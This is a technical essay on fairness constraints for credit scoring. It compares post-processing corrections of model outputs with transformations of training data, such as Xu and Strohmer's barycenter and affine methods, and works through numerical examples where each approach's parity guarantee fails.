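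Noarov and Roth's method also gives everyone with the same inputs the same score. Earlier methods that needed as few records randomized their predictions, while deterministic ones needed roughly α⁻⁶ records. A later fairness correction may still add randomness.

According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor from scratch. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor may therefore be unable to confirm that they meet the conditions of these theorems.

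Weaker conditions are enough when there is no fairness constraint. An omnipredictor is a score that a lender can convert, for many different losses, into decisions that compete with those of the best member of F. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor need not be right on average, because moving a score towards the truth for some people cannot make its decisions worse.

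In the coin-flip example, suppose everyone starts with a score of 0.5, and only people whose flips match have theirs raised to 0.9. The new score still does at least as well as any one-flip rule, but its average is 0.7 when only half the population repays.

Such a score would be risky for a fairness correction that relies on scores instead of outcomes. The lender would expect half of the people who still score 0.5 to default, but 90 per cent of them do. The lender would then misjudge its false positive rates and could violate the constraint it meant to satisfy. A score that has to support fairness constraints therefore needs more than good performance on every loss.

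The lender still has to choose F and cannot simply include every possible function, because the sample size Noarov and Roth require grows with the complexity of the benchmark class. If the lender later wants to protect a group it left out, or to match a richer class of models, the old guarantee no longer applies and the lender may have to train a new score.

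## Why output constraints prevent one design for every model

A lender that trains its own reusable score can choose F first, but a designer who prepares data for other people's models cannot. Xu and Strohmer argue that an output constraint does not suit such a designer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer must finish the fairness step before anyone has chosen the model class F.
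2. An output constraint refers to a model's predictions, so a designer can check or enforce it only on a particular fitted model.
3. The correction that enforces it depends on the distribution of that model's predictions in each group.
4. A correction computed for one model class may therefore be unfair or inaccurate for another, so the designer cannot settle on one in advance.

Xu and Strohmer emphasise accuracy, writing that in practice the optimum is "necessarily dependent on the choice of the model". The loss of fairness is a more serious problem for a designer who has promised parity.

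### Designers who act before the model exists

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that decides on loans and a government authority that oversees both. The bank's repayment records may be proprietary, so the bureau may never see Y, which it needs to estimate the best predictor m. The bureau may also be unable to trust the bank. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) considers a data owner who sells to two kinds of vendor, one indifferent to fairness and one trying to discriminate.

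The model can also change after someone has checked it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that an audit can take several months, during which a firm may replace a linear model with a neural network, or the reverse. Their auditor looks for models in the new class with the same disparity as the old model, but the firm must first tell the auditor what the new class is.

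A correction can depend on F even if the people computing it never see F. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) assumes that the post-processing team has only the predictions and Z, without the inputs, outcomes or model class.

### The order of the quantifiers

Two statements are easy to confuse:

- For every model, there is a correction that achieves parity.
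- There is one correction that achieves parity for every model.

The first is true, if the correction may break ties at random. The second is true only of corrections that make the scores useless.

A fixed correction consists of two functions, T₀ and T₁, which convert scores in groups 0 and 1. For any scores a and b, a model could give everyone in group 0 the score a and everyone in group 1 the score b. Parity then requires T₀(a) = T₁(b) for every a and b, so both functions must always return the same constant. A random correction must likewise draw everyone's output from the same distribution, whatever their group or original score.

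Forbidding the models to use Z does not help. A model that gives everyone the score a forces T₀(a) = T₁(a), so both groups need the same function T. If some set of inputs is more common in one group, a model that scores those inputs a and all others b forces T(a) = T(b), so T is constant again. Such a set exists unless X is already independent of Z, in which case no correction is necessary.

This exception makes a data constraint attractive. If a designer can make the inputs independent of Z, every function of those inputs alone satisfies parity. *FARE* (2022) aims for an approximate version, a single certificate that limits the disparity of any classifier trained on the released data. Such guarantees still depend on the population, because *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee parity for every classifier on every possible population.

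Some weaker output constraints do allow one correction for many models. Suppose the lender requires only equal average predictions, and each model is a least-squares fit with a free intercept for each group. Each group's average prediction then equals its average outcome, whatever else the model contains. In the two-group example, with outcomes x and x², subtracting 1/12 from predictions in group 0 and adding 1/12 in group 1 makes both averages 5/12. A designer can calculate these corrections from Y and Z before anyone fits a model.

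### Reusing one model's correction

The same two shifts achieve full parity for the group-wise lines but, as shown earlier, not for the exact predictor, whose predictions become

x − 1/12 in group 0 and x² + 1/12 in group 1.

The averages are equal, but the distributions are not. At rank u the gap between the groups is u − u² − 1/6, which is negative for roughly the lowest and highest fifths of each group and positive in between. Which group has the higher approval rate therefore depends on the cut-off:

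| Cut-off | Group 0, old shifts | Group 1, old shifts | Both groups, recomputed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| 0.4 | 51.7% | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 9.6% | 6.8% |

The old shifts are also inefficient. They leave 41 per cent of the original Wasserstein distance between the groups and add about 0.0069 (1/144) to the squared error, while the best predictor with the same remaining disparity would add 0.0029.

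Reusing the exact predictor's correction on the simpler models is worse. That correction turns a score v into (v + v²)/2 in group 0 and (v + √v)/2 in group 1. The fitted line for group 1 is x − 1/6, which is negative for a sixth of the group, so the correction is undefined for these people because it takes the square root of a negative score. Applied to the group averages, the correction changes 0.5 to 0.375 in group 0 and 0.333 to 0.455 in group 1, which reverses the gap.

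Shifts computed for one model sometimes work for another. The shifts computed for the lines also give exact parity for the group averages, because in both models, predictions differ between groups by the same constant. But the designer cannot know in advance that the analysts will choose such a model.

### Repeating the correction for every candidate

Xu and Strohmer point out that practitioners who want to compare fair models must repeat the correction for every model and every modification. They cannot safely correct only the most accurate candidate. In the earlier one-feature example, the model that fitted best before correction was much less accurate than the alternative afterward.

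Each new correction also needs its own check. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied one standard threshold method to several models in eight evaluations, covering fields such as lending, healthcare and education. The parity correction reduced the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. The failures therefore seem to come more from how the thresholds were estimated and the gaps measured than from the method itself, but a lender that refits automatically could easily make the same mistakes.

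### Keeping the sensitive attribute to the end

The correction differs by group, so the lender must keep Z in every applicant's record until the last step. Xu and Strohmer warn that this exposes sensitive information to attacks and leaks throughout the process. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, adds that collecting Z for every prediction is often infeasible.

*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) says that post-processing "usually" requires the sensitive attribute Z when the model is in use. Some methods estimate Z from the other inputs instead. Xu and Strohmer's complaint covers "explicit or implicit" sensitive information, so using an estimate would not fully answer it.

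### Combining a corrected score with other inputs

Xu and Strohmer also consider two organisations that build models in sequence. The first corrects its score and passes it to the second, partly to avoid sharing Z. If the second model uses only this score, its predictions also satisfy parity. Xu and Strohmer note that the first organisation has then, in effect, designed fair data.

Parity can disappear when the second organisation adds another input. Suppose a credit bureau's corrected score is uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups. A bank then adds 0.1 for applicants from the north of the town, where four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B live. If the score is unrelated to neighbourhood within each group, a cut-off of 0.9 approves 18 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B. To restore parity with its own correction, the bank would need Z, but giving it Z would defeat the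 purpose of withholding it.

A bank that trains for accuracy may undo the correction. In the two-group example, everyone's corrected score is (x + x²)/2. This rises with x, so the bank can recover x from it. If the bank can also infer the group from other inputs, it can predict x in one group and x² in the other, which restores the entire original gap.

Decisions that are each fair alone can be unfair in combination. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example that we can apply to two lenders using the same randomised rule. Everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance of approval, while half of group A has a 50 per cent chance and the other half is certain of approval. Both groups therefore have a 75 per cent approval rate at each lender. But if the lenders decide independently, 93.75 per cent of group B and 87.5 per cent of group A get at least one approval.

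Matching the whole distribution of approval chances would solve this problem if both lenders used the same rule, but not if they used different rules. Suppose each lender approves half of each group, but they approve the same half of group A and opposite halves of group B. Then only half of group A but all of group B can get a loan.

Composition seems a weaker argument for data constraints than Xu and Strohmer suggest, because a bank can also add new inputs to data that someone has made fair. *ABCFair* similarly notes that data providers cannot guarantee the fairness of other people's classifiers, since those people may introduce new biases. Either approach needs some control over what later users add. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) find that treating similar people similarly requires the designs of different stages to depend on each other to some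 extent, although later stages can remain flexible.

### How far the premises hold

Results in machine learning normally depend on the model class F, including those of regression on data prepared by Xu and Strohmer's method. Their method leaves practitioners to handle the error of fitting the prepared data, which varies with the class they choose. A fixed output correction differs because changing F can break the parity guarantee as well as reduce accuracy, and the person who made the guarantee may have no say in that change.

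Instead of a fixed correction, the designer could give the model builders the model-agnostic procedure, which works for every F. But the builders must have Z and be willing to follow the procedure. The case for a model-independent design therefore holds only if the designer acts first and cannot rely on the builders later.

Flexible learners weaken the claim about accuracy, because a correction recomputed for a model close to m loses little accuracy. But the designer still can't choose the correction in advance. In the earlier example, m runs from 0 to 1 in group 1 but only from 0.495 to 0.505 in group 0, so the correction for m multiplies differences in group 0 by about 50. If a new model's predictions for group 0 are all 0.002 too high, the overall squared error rises by only 0.000002. But if the lender extends the old correction in a straight line to cover the new scores, every corrected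 score in group 0 rises by about 0.10. Recomputing the correction would reduce that increase to 0.001.

A designer who controls the final output can wait until the model is trained and then adjust its output for fairness. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trains a separate adjustment on top of an existing model, which it treats as a black box. On three standard data sets, its trade-off between fairness and accuracy was nearly identical to that of a method that builds fairness into training. *FRAPPE* (2023) also lets a developer switch to another fairness definition by retraining only the correction. A lender that chooses its own models and may use the necessary data therefore has little reason to want one design for every model.

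Controlling the last step is not always enough, because earlier steps may already have removed people. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) gives the example of an employer that interviews only one or two minority candidates. Even if it hires them all, the overall result is unfair. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a recruitment system run by the public agency Barcelona Activa, found parity overall but substantial disparities between decision stages.

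Model independence also has drawbacks. McNamara and colleagues use the term "cost of mistrust" for what is lost when the decision-maker receives only cleaned data instead of being trusted with Z. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) argues that data treatments designed without regard to the classifier tend to change the data too much and reduce accuracy unpredictably. It instead trains a transformation of the inputs for one fixed classifier, using the classifier's predictions and gradients to balance accuracy against disparity. This method changes only the inputs but still constrains a particular model's outputs, so a lender that replaces the classifier may have to retrain the transformation.

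## Placing the constraint on the inputs, the target or both

A designer who must act before anyone chooses a model can put the fairness constraint on the training data. Xu and Strohmer replace the inputs X with X̃, a function of X and Z, and the outcome Y with Ỹ, a function of Y and Z. A credit bureau could transform its records this way and give them to a bank, which could then train any model it liked to predict Ỹ from X̃.

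### Dividing the error

The bank picks the f in F that minimises the average of (Ỹ − f(X̃))². By the orthogonal decomposition used earlier, this is the member of F closest to E(Ỹ|X̃), the average transformed outcome among people with the same transformed inputs. Call it f̃. The bank ultimately cares about the real outcome Y, and the triangle inequality gives Xu and Strohmer's inequality (12):

‖Y − f̃(X̃)‖ ≤ ‖Y − E(Ỹ|X̃)‖ + ‖E(Ỹ|X̃) − f̃(X̃)‖.

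The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the bank learned perfectly from the transformed data. The second is the bank's error in learning from those data. Only the second involves F, so the designer minimises the first and leaves the second to the bank, which already tries to reduce it by choosing and tuning models. Xu and Strohmer include any method that estimates a conditional expectation or probability, such as logistic regression or a random forest, even if it doesn't explicitly minimise squared loss.

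Minimising the first term does not always minimise the sum. A transformation that is slightly worse for a perfect learner might make the data much easier for a linear model. A designer could take advantage of this only if they knew F, because they need F to compute the second term.

### Changing only the target

Making Ỹ independent of Z is not enough if the inputs are left alone, even though a model learns to imitate its target. For example, let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let X be Z plus standard normal noise, and let Y = X. Members of group 1 have outcomes one point higher on average. The designer sets Ỹ = X − Z, which has the same standard normal distribution in both groups.

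The best linear predictor of Ỹ from X is 0.8X − 0.4. Its average is −0.4 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so changing the target reduces the gap only from 1 to 0.8. The best predictor among all functions of X also leaves a gap of about 0.8, so the remaining gap is not caused by restricting the model to linear functions. It remains because people with a high X are more likely to belong to group 1, and a model without Z cannot distinguish those whose target was reduced by 1. A model that also uses Z can learn X − Z exactly, and its predictions have no gap.

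Changing only the inputs has the opposite effect. Let X̃ = X − Z + 1/2, which has the same distribution in both groups. A model given only X̃ predicts X̃ for everyone and has no gap. A model also given Z can add Z − 1/2, which recovers Y and restores the full gap. If the designer also makes the same change to the outcome, so that Ỹ = Y − Z + 1/2, both models predict X̃.

| Training data | Gap, linear model without Z | Gap, linear model with Z |
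|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Target changed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Inputs changed | 0 | 1 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 |

### Four constraints and their guarantees

Xu and Strohmer consider three constraints on the data. The table adds the constraint on the target alone.

| Constraint | Models that use only the inputs | Models that also use Z |
|---|---|---|
| Ỹ independent of Z | No guarantee | Equal average predictions, if the model matches each group's average target |
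| X̃ independent of Z | Parity for every model | No guarantee |
| X̃ and E(Ỹ\|X̃,Z) each independent of Z | Parity for every model | Parity for a perfect learner, and limited disparity for a good one |
| (X̃,Ỹ) jointly independent of Z | Parity for every model | Z does not help to predict Ỹ |

Even for models that use Z, a target independent of Z guarantees only that average predictions are equal across groups. Suppose the inputs predict the target perfectly in one group and not at all in the other. An accurate model then gives varied predictions in the first group and the same prediction to everyone in the second.

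Inputs independent of Z give a much stronger guarantee, since every function of them satisfies parity. But it does not cover models that also use Z. In Xu and Strohmer's extreme case, Y is a multiple of Z, so a perfect learner with access to Z reproduces Y.

To cover these models too, Xu and Strohmer require E(Ỹ|X̃,Z), the prediction of a perfect learner, to be independent of Z. The data alone determine whether this holds. They would ideally want f̃(X̃,Z) itself to be independent of Z, but requiring that would again constrain the output. For single-number predictions, if an imperfect learner's root-mean-square distance from E(Ỹ|X̃,Z) is ε, its Wasserstein disparity D is at most √2 × ε, because its predictions in every group lie close to one common distribution. This limit falls as the model improves, though the disparity itself may rise at first, since a constant prediction has no disparity.

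The joint constraint restricts more than average losses. Suppose borrowers with the same X̃ have the same average loss in both groups, but the losses vary more in one group. Of the first three constraints, all but the one on Ỹ can still hold, and a model that predicts the chance of a very large loss would still benefit from knowing Z. Joint independence rules out this difference between the groups. When the data satisfy it, the best fit ignores Z in the usual model classes, such as linear models with a coefficient for Z or a separate model for each group.

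Xu and Strohmer recommend the joint constraint when a publisher doesn't know which columns later users will treat as inputs and which as outcomes. It reduces accuracy more than their preferred constraint does. Their procedure for satisfying it transforms all the columns together, so a person's new input values can depend on their outcome. The procedure therefore suits releasing historical records better than scoring new applicants, whose outcomes aren't known yet.

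### The optimal transformation

If X̃ is independent of Z, then E(Ỹ|X̃) is itself a fair predictor, so the designer's part of the error can never be smaller than the error of the overall fair optimum f*. To see when it can be equally small, split its square into three terms:

E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − E(Y|X̃,Z))²] + E[(E(Y|X̃,Z) − E(Ỹ|X̃))²].

The designer cannot change the first term. The second term measures how much information about Y the new inputs lose, even for someone who also knows Z. The third term measures how far the designer must move each group's predictions to make them fair, which is the barycenter problem again.

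To remove the second term, Xu and Strohmer use X̄, which they obtain by moving each group's inputs to the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' input distributions. With a single input, a person at the 70th percentile of their group receives the average of all the groups' 70th percentiles. If the input distributions have densities, this step is reversible within each group, so X̄ and Z together determine X, and E(Y|X̄,Z) equals m.

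For the third term, the designer chooses Ỹ so that its average given X̄ equals the fair prediction obtained by moving E(Y|X̄,Z) to its own barycenter. Lemma 5.3 states that these two choices solve the designer's problem, and that any reversible recoding of X̄ works equally well. The designer's part of the error then equals the error of f*. But this requires the fair prediction to be the same function of X̄ in every group. The lemma does not list this condition, and it can fail.

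### The affine method

The lemma gives the average that Ỹ should have at each value of X̄, but not the outcome to write in each person's record. Xu and Strohmer fill this gap by allowing only affine corrections, which multiply by a number (or a matrix) and add a constant. Conditional expectation is linear, so

E(aY + b | X̃,Z) = a E(Y|X̃,Z) + b,

where a and b may differ between groups. Applying the correction to the recorded outcomes therefore has the same effect on the conditional expectation as applying it to a perfect learner's predictions. This is how the method moves the correction ahead of training.

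A curved correction generally does not have this property. Suppose half of the people with certain inputs repay. Squaring their average outcome gives 0.25, but squaring their individual outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, leaves the average at 0.5.

For the inputs, the designer first computes each group's mean and covariance matrix, S_z. The next step is to find a common covariance matrix S that satisfies

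S = Σ p_z (S^½ S_z S^½)^½,

which the algorithm does by repeatedly inserting its current estimate into the right-hand side. Finally, the designer subtracts the group's mean from each person's inputs, multiplies by

T_z = S_z^(−½) (S_z^½ S S_z^½)^½ S_z^(−½),

and adds the overall mean. With one input, S^½ is the weighted average of the groups' standard deviations, and the method simply standardises the input within each group and rescales it.

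With several inputs, the method also equalises their correlations, which requires mixing them. Suppose income and savings both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in two equally large groups, but their correlation is 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The new income column is 0.97 × income + 0.11 × savings in the first group and 1.07 × income − 0.14 × savings in the second. Repairing each column separately would change nothing here, so a model could still use the difference in correlation to help infer the group. However, the new column is no longer quite income, which makes decisions based on it harder to explain.

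For the outcome, the designer needs the spread of its predictable part. In each group, let y_z be the average outcome and s_z the standard deviation of the best linear prediction of Y from X̃. With weighted averages ȳ and s̄, the new outcome is

Ỹ = ȳ + (s̄/s_z)(Y − y_z).

Dividing by the standard deviation of Y itself would be a mistake. If one group's outcomes contained more noise, the division would shrink the predictable part of that group's outcomes and create a new difference between the groups' predictions.

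Because this step uses linear prediction, the designer also relies on a model class. The transformation depends on how well a linear fit describes the predictable part of Y, though not on the bank's F. If the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal within each group, the linear fit is correct, and matching means and covariances makes X̃ fully independent of Z. With other distributions, the guarantee generally covers only means and covariances.

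After the transformation, yes-or-no columns no longer contain only zeros and ones. The algorithm can make them binary again by rescaling each value to a probability and drawing 0 or 1 at random, which adds noise. The bureau must also transform the inputs of every new applicant, so it needs their group, but the bank never has to see Z.

A designer who wants less than full parity can move each record only a fraction t of the way to its new value. In the example with X = Z plus noise, moving both the inputs and the target halfway leaves a gap of 0.5. Xu and Strohmer treat the results as an estimate of the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Their exact theorem does not apply because the information in the inputs changes as well as the target. The bank also has to train a new model for each value of t, whereas blending a fitted model's original and corrected predictions requires no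 retraining.

### One design for several model classes

In the earlier two-group example, X is uniform on [0,1] in both groups and the outcome Y is X in group 0 and X² in group 1. The inputs are already independent of Z, so the designer changes only the outcome. Replacing Y with (Y + Y²)/2 in group 0 and (Y + √Y)/2 in group 1 makes the outcome (X + X²)/2 in both groups. These are the curved corrections that failed when a lender reused them on other models' predictions. They work on the outcomes, which contain no noise and always lie between 0 and 1.

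The bank can now fit any model class to the new outcomes. Fitting a straight line gives x − 1/12, the same result the lender got by fitting a line to each group and then correcting the predictions. The table shows squared distances from m. The designer's part of each distance is 0.0083 in every row, while the bank's part depends on F.

| Model fitted to the new outcomes | Prediction | Bank's part | Total | Total when correcting after training |
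|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function | (x + x²)/2 | 0 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Straight line | x − 1/12 | 0.0014 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 |
| Tree with one split | 0.20 or 0.71 | 0.0205 | 0.0289 | 0.0356 |
| Constant | 5/12 | 0.0847 | 0.0931 | 0.0931 |

The squared parts add up here, apart from rounding, because at each x the transformation lowers one group's outcome by as much as it raises the other's. All four rows have the same design and parity guarantee, but the final predictor and its accuracy still depend on F.

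The two approaches differ only for the tree. Correcting separate trees after training produced three possible scores and required the lender to split tied applicants (at random in the figure above). Training on the new outcomes gives a single ordinary tree that splits at about x = 0.58 and is simpler and more accurate.

The affine method would make a cruder change, subtracting 1/12 from the outcomes in group 0 and adding 1/12 in group 1. These shifts failed as a correction to the model's outputs when the lender switched to a flexible model that used Z. If the lender instead trains on the shifted outcomes without Z, a flexible model learns (x + x²)/2 and a linear model again learns x − 1/12. Both satisfy parity because X is independent of Z.

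Changing the data can also recover information that post-processing loses. In the earlier one-feature example, where the outcome was 1.1G + X, training picked the group, G, and the corrected model had a loss of 2.21. If the designer first subtracts each group's average outcome, the new target is X. Training then picks X, which gives the best fair model, and the loss falls to 1.21.

A linear class can also gain. In the earlier example, Y = X, and the inputs were uniform in one group and normal in the other. The best fair linear model was a constant, at a mean squared distance of 0.083 from m. Moving both X and Y to their barycenter makes X̃ and Ỹ equal, so a single line predicts Ỹ perfectly and the distance falls to 0.00095. The bank's formula is then linear in X̃ but not in the original input. The affine method doesn't help here because the groups' means and variances already match.

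### Relabelling, reweighing and learned representations

Older methods that change only the training records' outcomes or weights have the same weakness as the target constraint. In the earlier town example, a model that uses only the neighbourhood predicts 0.9 for the north and 0.7 for the south, which leaves a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups.

After reweighing, the model predicts 0.87 for the north and 0.73 for the south, and the gap is still 8.3 points. A simple form of relabelling marks randomly chosen repayers in group A as defaulters and randomly chosen defaulters in group B as repayers, until both groups have a repayment rate of 80 per cent. This leaves a gap of 6.5 points. Neither method changes where people live, so the neighbourhood remains a proxy for the group.

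Methods that learn representations change the inputs instead. A typical one trains a neural network to encode each person's inputs so that they help predict the outcome but reveal little about the person's group. Xu and Strohmer compare their approach with two earlier methods, by Zemel and colleagues and by Calmon and colleagues, which encode the data as yes-or-no features and work only for classification. Their affine method also handles numerical outcomes, including several at once, and is computed from means and covariances instead of by training a network.

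### The best trade-off over all representations

Training a neural encoder can get stuck at a poor solution, and the result may depend on the network's design, learning rate and starting values. A developer who sees a large loss of accuracy cannot tell whether fairness requires it or the training went badly. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) gives a method for calculating the best possible trade-off without training an encoder. The method covers two groups and outcomes with finitely many values.

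They measure unfairness by the total variation distance between the two groups' encoded distributions. If this distance is at most γ, no decision rule that uses only the code can approve the two groups at rates that differ by more than γ. For a given γ, they look for the representation that allows the most accurate predictions. A representation may be random, so people with the same inputs can receive different codes.

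Two results make the search manageable. First, an optimal representation never needs to give the same code to two different input values from the same group. If it does, splitting that code in two keeps the disparity the same and makes predictions at least as accurate. Each code therefore stands for at most one input value from each group.

The second result is that inputs in the same group with the same outcome probabilities can be merged without affecting accuracy or fairness. For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation depends only on the group sizes and the distribution of m in each group, however many inputs there are. It becomes a small optimisation problem over pairs of m values, which for exact parity is a linear program closely related to optimal transport.

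When the outcome is yes or no and the loss is squared error, a code that pairs probabilities m₀ and m₁ from two equally large groups gives the prediction (m₀ + m₁)/2. Under exact parity, the most accurate pairing matches the groups by rank, and the resulting predictor is f*. Even a search over every possible representation therefore can't do better than f*, the best fair predictor.

Kozdoba and colleagues call their problem model-independent, and it does not depend on the form of the encoder. But its inputs include estimates of m, which come from an ordinary classifier, so a poor classifier will produce a misleading frontier. On standard data sets, the frontier was better than the trade-off achieved by a recent encoder with fairness guarantees, and much better than those of two widely used fair classification methods. These gaps suggest that existing methods lose more accuracy than fairness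 requires.

### Releasing data for unknown outcomes

The designer may not know which outcome later users will want to predict. Xu and Strohmer (2025) study this problem in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* as part of feature unlearning, which means removing the influence of a chosen feature, such as race, from whatever a developer releases. Their Theorem 4.3 states that the barycenter inputs X̄ are optimal for every outcome at once under several measures of usefulness, including how much of the outcome's variation the data can explain.

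The theorem measures usefulness as if the user had both X̄ and Z. This makes the proof short. Any release is a function of X and Z, and the user can recover X from X̄ and Z, so no other release can give them more information. The proof does not cover a bank that receives only X̄.

In the example with X = Z plus noise, suppose the designer releases X − Z for group 0 and its negative for group 1. This release is independent of Z, and together with Z it recovers X, so it is also optimal under the theorem. But a bank without Z can only use it to predict the overall average of Y = X, with a squared error of 1.25, compared with 0.25 using X̄. The theorem therefore supports X̄ as one way to preserve information, but it does not explain why X̄ is better than other reversible changes for users who never see the group. The 2023 paper made the stronger claim that X̄ alone contains all the information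 in any other release independent of Z.

Xu and Strohmer's 2025 paper also helps a designer who can make X̃ only approximately independent of Z. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. Processing X̃ further cannot increase its mutual information with Z, so a limit on that quantity also applies to the predictions of every model that uses X̃ alone. If the mutual information is at most 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the groups' approval rates differ from the overall rate by at most 10 percentage points on average. Even this small amount of information therefore allows a gap of up to 20 points between two equally large groups.

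## Where guarantees placed on the data fail

When the transformed inputs X̃ are exactly independent of Z, every model that uses only X̃ satisfies parity, whatever its class. But exact independence is hard to achieve, may no longer hold when the population changes, and does not make the data equally useful to every model.

### Matching only means and covariances

The affine method matches the groups' means and covariances, which usually leaves the inputs dependent on Z if they are not normally distributed. Suppose one group's input is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the other's is standard normal. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the method leaves them unchanged. A rule that selects people whose input is more than 1.5 away from zero picks nobody from the first group and 13.4 per cent of the second.

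The table compares the average and variance of the two groups' predictions for three simple models of this input. In each pair, the first figure is for the ±1 group and the second is for the normal group.

| Prediction | Averages | Variances |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x² | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Absolute value of x | 1 and 0.80 | 0 and 0.36 |

Xu and Strohmer's method guarantees that linear models trained on the transformed data will have predictions whose first two moments are independent of Z. They write that this holds for "any" model, but the method doesn't guarantee it for nonlinear ones, so the guarantee again depends on the model class F. Analysts can lose it by accident, because they routinely square columns, take logarithms or sort values into bins.

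The earlier example with uniform and normal inputs showed that even a linear score with matched means and variances can produce unequal approval rates. The gap can be much larger with several inputs. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that two inputs can each be harmless alone but together allow the greatest possible unfairness. The affine method can fail in the same way with three inputs. Suppose a lender uses three yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1, and each value is equally likely in both groups. The product of the three is always 1 in group A and always −1 in group B. Any two of them are distributed like independent coin flips in both groups, so the means and covariances already match, but the product of all three identifies the group. If the lender approves everyone whose inputs have a positive sum, it approves 25 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B.

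The method can even make a proxy reveal more about group membership. In the earlier town example, 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B live in the north. If north is coded as 1 and south as 0, the two groups have the same variance, so the method only shifts each group's average to 0.5. In group A, northerners then have the value 0.7 and southerners −0.3. In group B, northerners have 1.3 and southerners 0.3. Because these four values are all different, the new column identifies every person's group, up from 80 per cent with the original neighbourhood column.

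The algorithm's optional rounding step can repair this column if the designer rescales both groups' values with the same minimum and maximum. (The printed formula does not subtract the minimum, which gives southerners in group A a negative probability.) Half of each group then receives a 1, and the column is independent of Z, but the added noise makes the column less useful. The best prediction from the new column has a mean squared distance of 0.0084 from m, compared with 0.006 for the best fair rule that uses Z and 0.010 for a constant.

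Xu and Strohmer recommend the exact barycenter to anyone who needs strict parity and is not worried about overfitting or the amount of computation. They compare the affine method to linear regression, which people use even when the true relationship is curved because it is simple and robust. This is a reasonable defence if the designer describes the result as approximate. But a designer who promises parity to a regulator needs to know how far X̃ is from being independent of Z, and the usual test is to train a classifier to predict Z from X̃. The result also depends on the classifier's model class. In the three-input example, logistic regression would do no better than chance, although a flexible classifier with enough data could identify everyone's group.

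### Recodings that a limited learner cannot undo

Even with exact independence, accuracy depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. Under Lemma 5.3, every reversible recoding of the barycenter inputs X̄ is equally good because a perfect learner can undo it, but a limited learner may not be able to.

Let x be uniform on [−1,1] in both groups, and let the target be x itself. A linear model trained on x has no error. If the designer releases x³ instead, the best linear fit is 1.4x³, with a squared loss of 4/75, or 16 per cent of the target's variance. A tree with one split has a loss of 1/12 with either release, since cubing preserves the order of the values. So choosing between two releases that rank equally under the lemma can greatly change the loss for one model class without changing it for another.

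Xu and Strohmer choose X̄ itself, which is probably a sensible default. The barycenter moves people's inputs as little as possible on average, so a scale that suited linear models before the transformation will often still suit them afterwards. The designer can also release extra columns, such as both x and x³, which do not weaken the parity guarantee but can cause overfitting in a small data set.

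The case for the affine version is weaker when the inputs are not normally distributed. Xu and Strohmer use variance as a proxy for information, and they claim in Lemma 5.7 that the affine inputs have the largest variance of any release whose means and covariances match across groups. This cannot be right as stated, because multiplying every column by ten preserves the match and makes the variance a hundred times larger without adding information. The lemma therefore does not show that the affine inputs preserve the most information.

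### Inaccurate models that use the sensitive attribute

Xu and Strohmer's preferred constraint ensures parity for a perfect learner that uses Z, but an imperfect one can still violate it.

Suppose X̃ is uniform on [−1,1] in both groups. The target is X̃ in group 0 and 2|X̃| − 1 in group 1. Both targets are uniform on [−1,1], so a perfect learner satisfies parity. If we fit a separate straight line to each group, the line for group 0 is exact. In group 1 the target falls and then rises symmetrically, so the best line is flat and predicts 0 for everyone. A cut-off of 0.5 approves a quarter of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

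Xu and Strohmer reply that a model with poor accuracy is already severely unfair, so its dependence on Z matters less. This is not very convincing, because inaccuracy and disparity are separate problems. A constant prediction, for example, is inaccurate but satisfies parity. The linear model in the example is also perfectly accurate for half the population, and a lender might well choose it because it is easy to explain.

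A better reply is to withhold Z from the model, since parity then follows from the independence of X̃ alone. If the designer can't do that, the joint constraint, which makes X̃ and Ỹ together independent of Z, removes the difference between the two lines. It doesn't guarantee parity for models fitted to finite samples, though Xu and Strohmer say that it does so even for suboptimal models that use Z. Suppose 80 per cent of each group repays and a model predicts each group's average. If the smaller group has 25 records, its estimated average has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the two groups can easily receive different predictions by chance.

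### New applicants still need a group label

The affine method transforms each group differently, so the designer needs Z for every new applicant. Post-processing also requires Z, but a designer who transforms the data can withhold Z from the people who build and run the model.

In the earlier example, X is Z plus standard normal noise, so group 1 scores one point higher on average. The designer releases X̃ = X − Z + 1/2. If the lender trains a model on X̃ but gives it the untransformed X of new applicants, the full one-point gap returns.

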